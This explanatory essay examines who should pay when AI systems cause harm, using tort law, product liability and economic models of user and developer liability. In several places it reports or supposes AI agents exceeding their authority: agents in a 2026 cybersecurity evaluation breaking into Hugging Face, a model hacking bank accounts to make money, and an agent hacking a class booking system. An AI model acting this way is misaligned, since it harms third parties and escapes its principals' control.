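# Should harms from capable AI fall on developers, deployers or end users?

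## Who can be held liable when an AI system causes harm?

Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm. When an AI system injures someone or damages their property, the law can place the cost on the company that built the underlying model, the business that deployed the system, or the person who used it. In the United States, most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges have largely made case by case and which differs from state to state. American courts have decided few cases about general-purpose AI, so lawyers are mostly predicting how old rules will apply.

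### From developer to third party

A clinic might use an AI agent to book appointments and sort patients by urgency. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as changing a calendar or sending a message, with little or no human oversight. The clinic's agent runs on a model that an AI company trained and that the clinic pays to access. One evening a patient types that her chest has felt tight since lunch. The agent books her in for the following week, and she has a heart attack overnight. On another day the agent cancels a man's follow-up visit to free a slot for someone else, and his infection spreads.

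The AI company is the developer. It trains the model and decides its design and safeguards, including what data to train it on, whether to test it on medical complaints, and what it will refuse to do. The clinic is the deployer, the business or professional that puts the system to work for customers, patients or staff. It controls the setting, including which calendars and records the agent can reach, when a message goes to a nurse instead, and whether anyone reads the logs. The woman with chest pain is the end user, who gives the system instructions or relies on its output. She controls what she types and how far she trusts the answer. The man with the infection is a third party, someone harmed who neither bought nor used the system and has no control over it.

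*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their care, and a liability scheme has to work for both.

The chain behind an AI system often includes more than a developer, a deployer and a user. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts seven stages, starting with chip makers and including cloud providers and data suppliers. One company can also be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it builds its GPT models and offers them to the public as ChatGPT. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and tighten the safeguards the day after an accident, but it mostly loses that ability if it publishes the model for anyone to download. If a business builds an agent on such an open model and runs it on a cloud provider's machines,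 and the agent harms another company, it is unclear whether the developer, the business or the cloud provider should pay (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

### What a plaintiff has to prove

The default route to compensation is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the injured person who sues) has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that her loss is of a kind courts compensate, typically physical injury or property damage.

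Duty is usually the easiest of these. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and this duty does not come from a contract (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). So the woman with chest pain can sue the developer even though she has never dealt with it and may not know its name.

Breach is harder to establish. Courts look at statutes, expert opinion and industry practice, and they generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the economic core of the test as a formula: a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose that sending every mention of chest pain to a nurse would cost the clinic $20,000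 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million loss by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent $50,000 a year in expected harm, so by that formula the clinic is negligent without it. Nobody has figures this precise for a general-purpose model, and the norms of careful AI development are still forming.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must first show that she would have escaped injury if the defendant had been careful. The evidence may be in the developer's records, and a person whose bank password a criminal steals with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can often infer fault from the circumstances, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. That seems right for red lights, because everyone knows what a careful driver does. Fault is harder to infer from an AI system's triage answer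 that may have been defensible given what the patient typed.

The injury must also have been foreseeable. This requirement gives a developer its best defence, because courts now tend to release a defendant from liability when someone else's unforeseeable misuse came between the defendant's conduct and the harm. AI companies weaken that defence each time they publish warnings about how criminals might use their models. But courts apply foreseeability flexibly. Some have protected gun manufacturers from liability for shootings that anyone could foresee, partly because they thought such liability undesirable, and van der Merwe and colleagues think that states could differ over AI in the same way.

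A developer could plausibly lose a lawsuit in three hypothetical cases. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a developer releases a model without decent safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a worm. A real escape from testing happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident.

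Claims against deployers and end users have the same elements, and often involve conduct that courts know better. Courts have long heard cases about clinics that handle urgent patients badly. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a lawyer who files invented citations has breached a professional duty whether the citations came from a database or a language model.

### Strict liability and defective products

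If the clinic and the developer both took reasonable care and the agent still made its mistake, the patient bears the loss under negligence law. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. The alternative is strict liability, under which the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took care.

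American law imposes strict liability on a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Building frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the harms might be very large. But judges are reluctant to add to the list, and they typically refuse to hold makers strictly liable on this basis once a dangerous object has left their hands. A developer that hosts its own model still controls it, which might count against the developer. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Calo still expects liability for negligence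 to push companies toward better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

Product liability offers another route. It covers three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones.
- A design defect is a danger in the design itself that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced.
- Failure to warn is liability for not giving adequate notice of a product's risks.

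Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, meaning the plaintiff need not show carelessness. A design claim compares the product with what the maker could reasonably have done, and a warning claim depends on whether the warning was adequate, so in many states both come close to negligence. The patient's natural claim against the developer is that the model's design was defective because a reasonable alternative would have recognised a possible heart attack. Manufacturing defects fit AI poorly, since every copy of a model is the same. Herbosch nonetheless argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer's liability stricter than it is under a design claim.

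All of this depends on whether the law treats the system as a product. In 2024, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, the most common view appeared to be that software was not a product unless it came inside a physical object. In the leading case since then, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with its characters. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed her to proceed with her claim that the app was a defectively designed product. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, explains that plaintiffs frame their cases this way because American law strongly protects speech, which makes a suit over a chatbot's words hard to win. A suit over a product's design lets the plaintiff rely on established standards of care.

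The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether the case may continue, so Tran overstates the ruling in writing that the court resolved the matter cleanly as a design defect. One trial court's ruling also does not bind other courts. Still, it made yes a somewhat more likely answer for consumer chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), a commentary on the case, ranks design liability as the most immediate legal danger for AI companies. In the European Union, a new directive makes it easier from December 2026 to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

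### Splitting the bill

Often more than one party is at fault. For example, a jury might award the heart patient $2 million and put 60% of the fault on the clinic and 40% on the developer.

Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the whole $2 million from either the developer or the clinic. If the developer pays the full amount, it can usually try to recover the clinic's $1.2 million share from the clinic.

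Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share. The developer owes $800,000, and if the clinic has no money, the patient does not recover the rest.

Indemnity is a duty, usually created by contract, to reimburse someone else for what they have had to pay. If the clinic agreed to indemnify the developer when it signed up for the model, the patient can still sue the developer, but the clinic ends up paying. Such a clause can undo a court's allocation of liability, because a developer that loses the case may bear little of the cost if its customer is solvent.

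### Paying victims and preventing harm

Liability has two aims, to compensate people who suffer harm and to deter careless conduct. Liability rules usually serve both, but they can serve only one. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes among its options a no-fault scheme that would quickly compensate people harmed by AI agents, without anyone having to establish blame. Such a fund could serve victims well, but it would give companies no reason to be more careful unless each company's payments depended on how safe its systems were.

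Who pays matters little to the patient, as long as someone does, but it is crucial for deterrence. The threat of damages works only on a party that expects to pay them and can reduce the risk. The rules below are assessed on deterrence, that is, on whether they give developers enough reason to build safer systems.

A common starting point in the economics of law is the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Applying this idea, Curl and Rozenshtein would hold deployers responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures in their applications, and end users for sophisticated misuse that a deployer could not reasonably have anticipated. They also see a case for developer liability, because it stops developers from shifting the costs of their models onto everyone else, but they caution that many harms are outside a developer's sole control.

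The principle that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply doesn't quickly settle the clinic's case. The clinic could have sent patients with chest pain to a nurse for $20,000 a year. Teaching the model to recognise an emergency might have cost the developer far more, but that single expense would have covered every clinic that uses the model. Which of them could have avoided the harm more cheaply depends on costs that the developer is probably in the best position to know.

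### Washington's bet on liability

In the autumn of 2026 the US administration backed liability as its preferred way to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). Bessent also accused the AI companies of asking for an exemption, but the record is more mixed. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between companies, which is much more limited than immunity from suits over harm.

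Eastland (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that by October Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

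The lawyers and researchers who commented were much less sure that existing law was adequate. Eastland found few precedents on whether the company that designed an AI agent or the one that deployed it owes damages when the agent goes rogue. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Lior had told Axios in August that the frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host and deploy models should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

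Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, went further. He warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and that "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A small Australian case shows how that might happen. A man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and he had apparently asked only for a place in the class. A negligence claim would also be weak, because losing a place in a class is neither physical injury nor property damage. Later in October, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposed three legal changes to make AI companies answerable for their systems' conduct. Members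 of Congress have also drafted liability bills.

The administration's positions are hard to reconcile. In March the White House (2026) had published a framework for federal AI legislation that would bar states from penalising developers for unlawful conduct by third parties, including users, involving their models. Under that rule, a developer would have a strong argument against liability whenever a user gave the harmful instruction, however weak the model's safeguards were. Bessent's promise that creators will be liable would therefore cover much less than it seems to.

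On November 12, officials from the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least 12 months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, called this a turnaround. The advice concerns penalties from regulators, and agencies have no general power to waive a private person's right to sue. So the patient in the clinic could still bring her claim, but it would remain uncertain which company would have to pay.

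A prior question is whether to rely this heavily on liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law has an important but secondary role, because cases take years and some harms are too diffuse or too large for damages to address. If they had to choose between regulation and tort law for frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation.

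## When does liability on users lead developers to build safer systems?

A developer can have a reason to build safer systems even if nobody can sue it. If a clinic is liable for harm its AI booking agent does, it will pay more for a safer agent, and developers who want the clinic's business will build one. This is the best argument for holding users liable, and economists have worked it out in some detail for ordinary products.

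Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked whether the maker should pay when a customer injures someone else with its product, as when a lawnmower flings a stone into a neighbour's eye. Customers have a reason to pay for features that protect themselves, such as a guard that keeps the blade away from their feet, but much less reason to pay for features that protect the neighbour unless they are liable for the injury.

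The user in this argument is whoever buys the product. With AI, the buyer is often a deployer, such as the clinic, rather than the patient typing to the agent.

### Hay and Spier's model

The probability that one unit of the product injures a third party is π(x, y), where x is the maker's spending on safety and y is the user's spending on care. More of either lowers the probability. For the clinic's agent, x might pay for training the model to recognise emergencies and y for a nurse to read the logs. Much of a user's care is attention. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) studies an AI system that handles some situations alone and leaves the rest to a human operator, whose attentiveness depends partly on how the law splits liability.

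Hay and Spier model an injury that causes damages of d and a user with assets of w, who is solvent if w is at least d. They assume that users can see exactly how safe each product is when they buy it, that makers compete perfectly, and that liability is strict.

Suppose the law charges only the user. Makers then pay no damages, and competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, which in the model is just x. A solvent user's expected cost per unit is the price, plus the cost of care, plus the expected damages:

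x + y + π(x, y) × d

Society's cost is the same sum, because the maker spends x, the user spends y and third parties would otherwise expect to lose π(x, y) × d. A user who minimizes their own total cost therefore picks the levels of safety and care that also minimize society's. At those levels, one more dollar spent by the maker or the user would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. A maker that offered less safety would charge less, but its customers would face higher damages and would do better with a rival.

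Under Hay and Spier's Proposition 1, liability on users alone is efficient if users are solvent. Users take the right amount of care and demand the right safety features. They also buy the right quantity, because they bear the full social cost of each extra unit. A clinic that pays for its agent's mistakes would stop using the agent for chest pain if those mistakes cost more than a nurse's time.

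The result does not depend on who can prevent the harm more cheaply. If the maker could prevent it for a tenth of what it would cost the user, a solvent user would pay the maker to do so.

Charging only the maker works less well in the model. The maker would still design a safe product and would raise its price to cover expected damages. But users would owe nothing after an accident, so they would have no financial reason to be careful. Hay and Spier attribute this difference to their assumption that users can observe a product's safety, while makers cannot observe or control what users do after the sale. That assumption is reasonable for lawnmowers but fits an AI model on the developer's own computers much less well, because the clinic cannot see how often the model misses a heart attack, while the developer can watch how customers use it. So the case for charging users alone seems weaker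 for hosted AI, even if every user is solvent.

### A $5,000 safeguard

Suppose a developer could add an emergency check to the clinic's agent for $5,000 per customer per year. The check would cut the yearly chance of a $1,000,000 harm from 2% to 0.5%, so expected harm would fall by $15,000 a year, from $20,000 to $5,000. A clinic that knows these figures and expects to pay for the harm will pay up to $15,000 a year extra for the safer version. If developers compete, the extra charge should settle near $5,000, leaving the clinic about $10,000 a year better off. The clinic would rightly turn down an equally effective check that cost $20,000 a year, because it would cost more than the expected harm it prevented.

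Real clinics will often value the check at less than $15,000. A clinic counts only the harm that it believes the check will prevent, that it could afford to pay for, and that a court would make it pay for. So it buys the check if:

(reduction in probability it believes in) × (the smaller of d and w) × (chance of being held liable) ≥ cost of the safeguard

For an informed and solvent clinic that is certain to be held liable, the left side is 0.015 × $1,000,000 × 1, or $15,000. Each term can shrink to a third of its full value, if the others hold, before the clinic stops buying. That gives four conditions:

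- The clinic needs assets of at least about $333,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. (When users fall short, Hay and Spier would make the maker cover the difference.)
- It must believe that the check cuts the risk by at least half a percentage point. A clinic that thinks all agents are equally safe will buy the cheapest.
- It must see at least a one-in-three chance that a court would hold it liable. Hay and Spier note that a low chance of being held responsible has similar effects to a lack of assets. The man whose follow-up visit the agent cancelled may never find out why, and then he will not sue.
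- Some developer must offer the safer version at a price the clinic will pay.

Moderate shortfalls can add up. A clinic that has $700,000 in assets, believes the check lowers the risk of harm by one percentage point, and sees a 60% chance of liability values the check at $4,200 and does not buy it. With only one of those shortfalls, the clinic would have valued the check at $9,000 or more.

The test also applies to negligence. Under Learned Hand's formula, a clinic that refuses a $5,000 safeguard against $15,000 of expected harm is negligent, so in principle it has the same reason to buy the safeguard. But the patient would also have to prove causation. If that is hard, the clinic is less likely to be held liable and will pay less for safety.

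### Whether developers sell what users would buy

Hay and Spier assume perfect competition, which describes frontier AI poorly because only a few companies build it. They left imperfect competition for later work. They also assume that safety adds the same cost to each unit sold, whereas a safeguard trained into a model is largely a one-off expense.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market closer to the AI industry, in which one developer sells access to several competing firms and only those firms bear the cost of accidents. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then bargains with the developer over the access fee, adds any safety training of its own, and competes for customers. The developer never pays for an accident, but it can still gain from safety because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model. The demand for safety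 therefore reaches the developer, as the argument for making users liable requires.

However, the developer receives only part of a safeguard's benefit, because it invests before negotiating fees and the negotiations leave the rest with its customers. Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer $1 million once and would save each of 100 clinics $15,000 over its lifetime, or $1.5 million in total. If the developer can capture half of that through higher fees, it collects only $750,000, so it does not build the safeguard. Together, the clinics would be willing to pay more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

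Tsoy's formulas also imply that heavier penalties for customers can raise the developer's spending on safety only until customers find it worthwhile to do safety training of their own. After that, the developer's work is worth only what it saves customers in training costs, which do not depend on the penalty. Further increases make customers spend more, so the finished applications still get safer, but the developer spends the same and the underlying model does not improve.

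Tsoy also extends the model to make the developer liable and gets similar results. This makes sense if fees adjust depending on who pays for accidents. However, the model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that liability on professionals affects the companies that make their tools. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) studied US states that capped damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses, using data from 1985 to 2005. The caps reduced what doctors stood to lose in malpractice suits. In theory, this could increase innovation by making doctors more willing to try risky new devices, or reduce it by making them less interested in devices that protect them from being sued. Patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower with caps in place. The effect was much stronger in specialties where patients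 often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics, where it was small and statistically insignificant. Patenting of instruments outside medicine showed no effect.

That roughly fits the argument for making users liable, but patents measure invention, not safety. The drop was also concentrated among inventors in the states that passed the caps. Device makers can sell nationwide, so if they were responding only to demand, their location should have mattered less. Galasso and Luo attribute a sizable part of the effect to practising doctors who invent devices and faced the liability themselves. Few AI developers are in that position, so liability on their customers may affect them less.

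### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Another common defence of user liability is that the user is the least-cost avoider. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this case against a US Senate bill that would hold AI providers liable when people use their tools to violate securities law, unless the providers took reasonable preventive steps. A brokerage has a compliance team that knows the rules and what the firm uses the model for. On this view, even an individual investor can probably get legal advice about one activity for less than a developer would spend guarding against every possible violation.

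This seems right for securities law, where the legality of an act often depends on facts the developer does not have. It is less convincing for failures that recur across many customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reproduces sensitive training data. Fixing the model once is more reliable than asking every company that builds on it to add its own safeguard. Users also need to know about a danger before they can easily avoid it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand their own use best but may not know about failures that others further up the supply chain have identified.

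So the principle does not always assign liability to the user. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) used it in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* to argue for strict liability over Learned Hand's test. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies a version of it to AI agents and holds the agent's provider primarily responsible for actions outside the agent's authorised scope and for unsafe automation that the provider controls.

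The principle is also hard to apply when several parties can each reduce the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that in such cases a party that faces no liability will invest too little in safety. Hay and Spier's model suggests, however, that a developer nobody can sue still loses sales if its product is dangerous, though this depends on customers being solvent, informed and likely to be held liable.

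*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against holding developers liable for their customers' misuse. Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball argues that AI will have so many uses that making developers pay for misuse would be like charging them for the harms of civilisation itself. Ball also expects plaintiffs to pursue whoever has the most money, and gives the example of Manus, an AI agent marketed by a Chinese startup and run partly on an Anthropic model. If a firm used Manus in a way that caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed.

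The comparison with electricity has an important weakness because a developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, while a power company cannot tell which of its customers is using a computer for fraud. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for. Rather than rely on user liability to get these tasks done, Ball would protect developers from misuse suits only if they met the safety standards of a licensed private body, and would remove that protection if they were reckless or grossly negligent.

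### Contracts in place of tort

Customers and developers could also agree on who pays for harm. The clinic could refuse to buy an agent unless the developer promised to reimburse it for the agent's mistakes. Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work?* proposes that AI systems negotiate such contracts for commercial uses of agents, with terms that depend on the risk. A florist might get a much more generous indemnity than a hospital. In return, developers would be shielded from tort claims, though they would probably have to publish basic safety information so that customers could compare models. Ball accepts that the scheme probably would not cover catastrophic risks.

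Existing contracts mostly leave liability with users. Software companies sell their products "as is" and disclaim liability in terms that consumers have little power to change, as Ball acknowledges. Companies that sell AI legal services also often limit their liability by contract, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026).

Competition might not fix this. In *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, Choi and Spier (2014) consider a market in which customers cannot see how careful a firm is. A promise to pay for accidents would give the firm a reason to take care. But firms have an incentive to promise too little, because offering less compensation at a lower price can attract the customers who rarely have accidents.

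Hua and Spier (2019), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, find that a firm accepts liability in its contracts and invests efficiently in safety if accident-prone customers benefit least from the product, net of the harm they expect to suffer. If those customers benefit most, the firm disclaims liability and invests too little, and legal intervention is needed. Both papers concern accidents to customers, who at least have a contract with the firm.

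One reader of the Hyperdimensional essay objected that third parties have no obligation to contract with an AI company, and that the terms they would accept depend on what tort law would give them without a contract. Ball replied that contracts can help with some harms to third parties, and he suspected that the harms contracts cannot address are relatively rare.

Contracts can help move the cost. But the clinic has a financial reason to ask the developer for an indemnity only because people its agent injures can sue the clinic. If the law shielded both companies from tort claims, injured third parties would get only what the companies had chosen to offer them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would instead widen liability by extending negligence to some economic and emotional injuries, where a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human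 wrongdoing.

Another reader was content to let contracts deal with harm to users, but saw gaps where the user could not reasonably have foreseen harm to third parties and where people who misuse the AI cannot pay. Users have no reason to ask for a safeguard against a harm they cannot foresee, and little reason to pay for one if they have no assets.

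## What happens when the party held liable cannot pay?

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes, or if nobody can make it pay. The term covers a company that is slightly short of money as well as a person who owns nothing. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that injurers disregard the damages they cannot pay when they decide how to act. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000, and the victim bears the other $70,000.

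An injurer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and takes up risky activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses only because it cannot lose more than $100 million.

Some AI deployers are in a similar position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* describes young companies that sell AI legal advice. They have little money but can serve thousands of people cheaply, so one systematic error could cause losses far beyond what they could pay.

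### How care depends on assets

In Shavell's model an injurer chooses how much care to take, y, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(y). If an accident causes harm of d, the best level of care for society minimizes y + p(y) × d. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer whose assets w are less than d instead minimizes

y + p(y) × w

An injurer who owns very little takes no care. Above some level of assets, injurers take more care the more they own, but they take the efficient amount only when their assets cover the whole harm.

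An injurer's inability to pay weakens the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care owes nothing, while under strict liability the same care only reduces the chance of having to pay. Poor injurers take the same care under either rule. But once assets reach some level below d, taking due care costs less than risking a negligence judgment, and care jumps to the efficient level.

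The $5,000 emergency check for the clinic's agent cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million harm from 2% to 0.5%. A clinic with $100,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so under strict liability the check is worth only 0.015 × $100,000, or $1,500, to the clinic. The clinic does not buy it, because the check pays for itself only for a clinic with at least about $333,000 in assets.

Under negligence, a clinic that installs the check avoids all liability if courts accept the check as due care. It then saves 2% of its assets in expected damages instead of 1.5%, and the break-even asset level drops to $250,000.

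| Clinic's assets | Value of the check to the clinic under strict liability | Value under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| $300,000 | $4,500 | $6,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

So a clinic with $300,000 buys the check under negligence but not under strict liability, and a clinic with $100,000 buys it under neither.

The advantage of negligence depends partly on how courts treat causation. In principle, a careless clinic should pay only for accidents that the check would have prevented. If courts could identify those accidents perfectly, the check would save the clinic 1.5% of its assets under either rule, and the break-even levels would be the same. Negligence also doesn't discourage a careful clinic from overusing a risky agent, because the clinic doesn't pay for accidents that the check fails to prevent.

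### Why poor injurers buy too little insurance

Liability insurance could in theory cover what the liable party cannot pay, but those least able to pay damages have the least reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. The clinic with $100,000 has even less reason to buy. Without the check, full cover at a fair price would cost it $20,000 a year, and only $2,000 of that would protect its own assets.

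In the model, a risk-neutral injurer that could not pay for the harm in full never buys liability insurance. A risk-averse injurer buys none if its assets are below a critical level. Demand for insurance is even lower under a negligence rule, because a careful injurer has nothing to insure against unless it is unsure how a court will judge its conduct.

### Making the developer pay the rest

Hay and Spier's remedy is residual developer liability, under which the user pays first and the developer pays what the user cannot. If the clinic's agent causes the $1 million harm, the clinic pays $100,000 and the developer pays $900,000. The check is then worth $13,500 to the developer (0.015 × $900,000) and $1,500 to the clinic, which restores its full value of $15,000.

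Without the check, the developer would have to add $18,000 a year to its price to cover expected damages. With it, the developer would add $9,500, made up of $4,500 for damages and $5,000 for the check. The clinic's yearly cost, including its own expected liability, would fall from $20,000 to $10,000, so even a clinic that cared only about money would choose the safer agent.

Hay and Spier prove in their Proposition 2 that if users are all alike and have limited assets, no strict liability rule does better than making the user pay first and the maker pay the rest. The user still takes too little care, because it has only $100,000 at stake, but it takes more care than it would with nothing at stake. This is why the rule makes the user pay first. The product's price includes the expected harm that the user cannot cover, so users also buy the right amount. A tax on the product could achieve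 that too, but it would give the maker no reason to improve the design.

Joint and several liability would also make a liable developer cover the clinic's shortfall, but it would not make the clinic pay first.

### Harmless users may pay for harmful ones

Residual liability works less well when users differ. Hay and Spier consider a case in which users have no assets, some are much more dangerous than others, and the maker cannot tell which. The maker then has to charge everyone a price that reflects the average harm.

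In the paper's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. All of them should have the product, since even the harmful buyers value it at one cent more than the $310 total of production cost and harm.

If only users are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. Under residual liability, the average harm is $3 per unit, so the price would have to be $13. That is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they leave. The maker must then charge the remaining, harmful buyers $310, which they are willing to pay, so the rule prevents no harm. For every 100 potential buyers, the total gain to society falls from $296.02 to one cent.

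Propositions 3 and 4 give the general result that the better rule depends on which group is quicker to leave when the price rises. If harmful users are more price-sensitive, residual liability is always better than liability on users alone. If harmless users are more price-sensitive, either rule may be better, and a wider spread in harmfulness favours liability on users alone.

The example shows only that this can happen. If the harmless buyers valued the product at $13.01, they would all stay. This part of the model also assumes that nobody can make the product safer, so it leaves out the main benefit of making developers liable.

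It is hard to say which case fits AI. A fraud ring that earns a lot from a model would probably pay far more for it than a student who uses it to polish essays, and that is the bad case for residual liability. But the ring might switch to a free model as soon as the price rose. The assumption that sellers cannot tell users apart is too strong when a developer runs its own model, because the developer can watch accounts and close the dangerous ones. The assumption fits much better when the developer publishes the model for download. A developer that gives its model away has no price to raise, so it might stop publishing in response to residual liability.

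Differences in wealth cause another problem when some users can pay in full, others have nothing, and the maker cannot tell them apart. Solvent users have to pay for their own accidents, so they don't want a price that also covers other people's. Makers compete for them by offering a product so heavily engineered for safety that insolvent users have no reason to choose it. Solvent users then get more safety than is worth its cost. Hay and Spier find that residual liability is still the better rule if enough users are insolvent, and that the distortion disappears if makers can see who is solvent. A developer could probably check whether business customers are solvent by asking for accounts or proof of insurance, but checking millions of individual subscribers would be much harder.

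All of this assumes perfect competition. *Probing the case for manufacturer liability for harms caused by judgment-proof consumers* (Friehe, Rössler and Schulte, 2023) replaces the competing makers with a monopolist and finds that residual liability still does better than liability on users alone if the monopolist can tell users apart, or if users differ only in wealth. If users differ in how much harm they cause and the monopolist cannot tell them apart, the case for residual liability is weaker. A monopolist already tends to sell too little to keep its price high, and liability for customers who cannot pay gives it a reason to sell even less.

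Friehe and colleagues also summarise work by Hua and Spier on online platforms whose business customers may harm people and be unable to pay. Making the platform partly liable can help, because the platform can charge more to deter risky businesses and spend money on finding and removing them. A developer that sells access to its model can take similar steps. The argument for residual liability therefore seems strongest for hosted models and weakest for models anyone can download.

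### Deliberate misuse

User liability works worst when the user means to do harm. A clinic that might have to pay for accidents wants a safer agent, at least up to a point, but a fraudster would pay extra for a model without safeguards. Demand from such users gives developers a reason to leave safeguards out.

Wrongdoers are often poor, anonymous or abroad. Suppose a fraudster has $50,000, causes $1 million in losses and has a 2% chance of being identified and successfully sued. The expected payment is $1,000, or 0.1% of the harm. Residual liability would leave the developer to pay almost all of the rest, so in these cases it would have practically the same effect as full developer liability.

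Criminal law helps to some extent. Shavell notes that the threat of prison may deter people who have no assets to lose. But it deters an anonymous user in another country little more than the threat of damages does. Hay and Spier think even civil and criminal penalties together would generally be insufficient.

American courts have traditionally refused to hold a maker liable when a customer deliberately used its product to injure someone, according to Hay and Spier. One worry is where liability would stop. Timothy McVeigh built the Oklahoma City bomb from fertiliser and diesel fuel and carried it in a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask, but do not answer, whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the rental firm should all have paid for the 168 deaths.

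### Ball's safe harbour

Ball's safe harbour would protect developers from misuse suits in return for oversight. A government commission would license several private standards bodies, and developers could opt to seek certification from one of them. The body would audit each developer about once a year.

If the commission revoked a body's licence, every developer the body had certified would lose protection at once. Ball includes this rule to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, and accepts that it is crude.

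The immunity would not cover a developer's own use of its models, such as a test in which a model escapes and defrauds people. It also would not block consumer protection or civil rights claims. Legislators could limit the immunity to incidents below a threshold, for example $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer might get only a presumption that it took reasonable care, or no protection.

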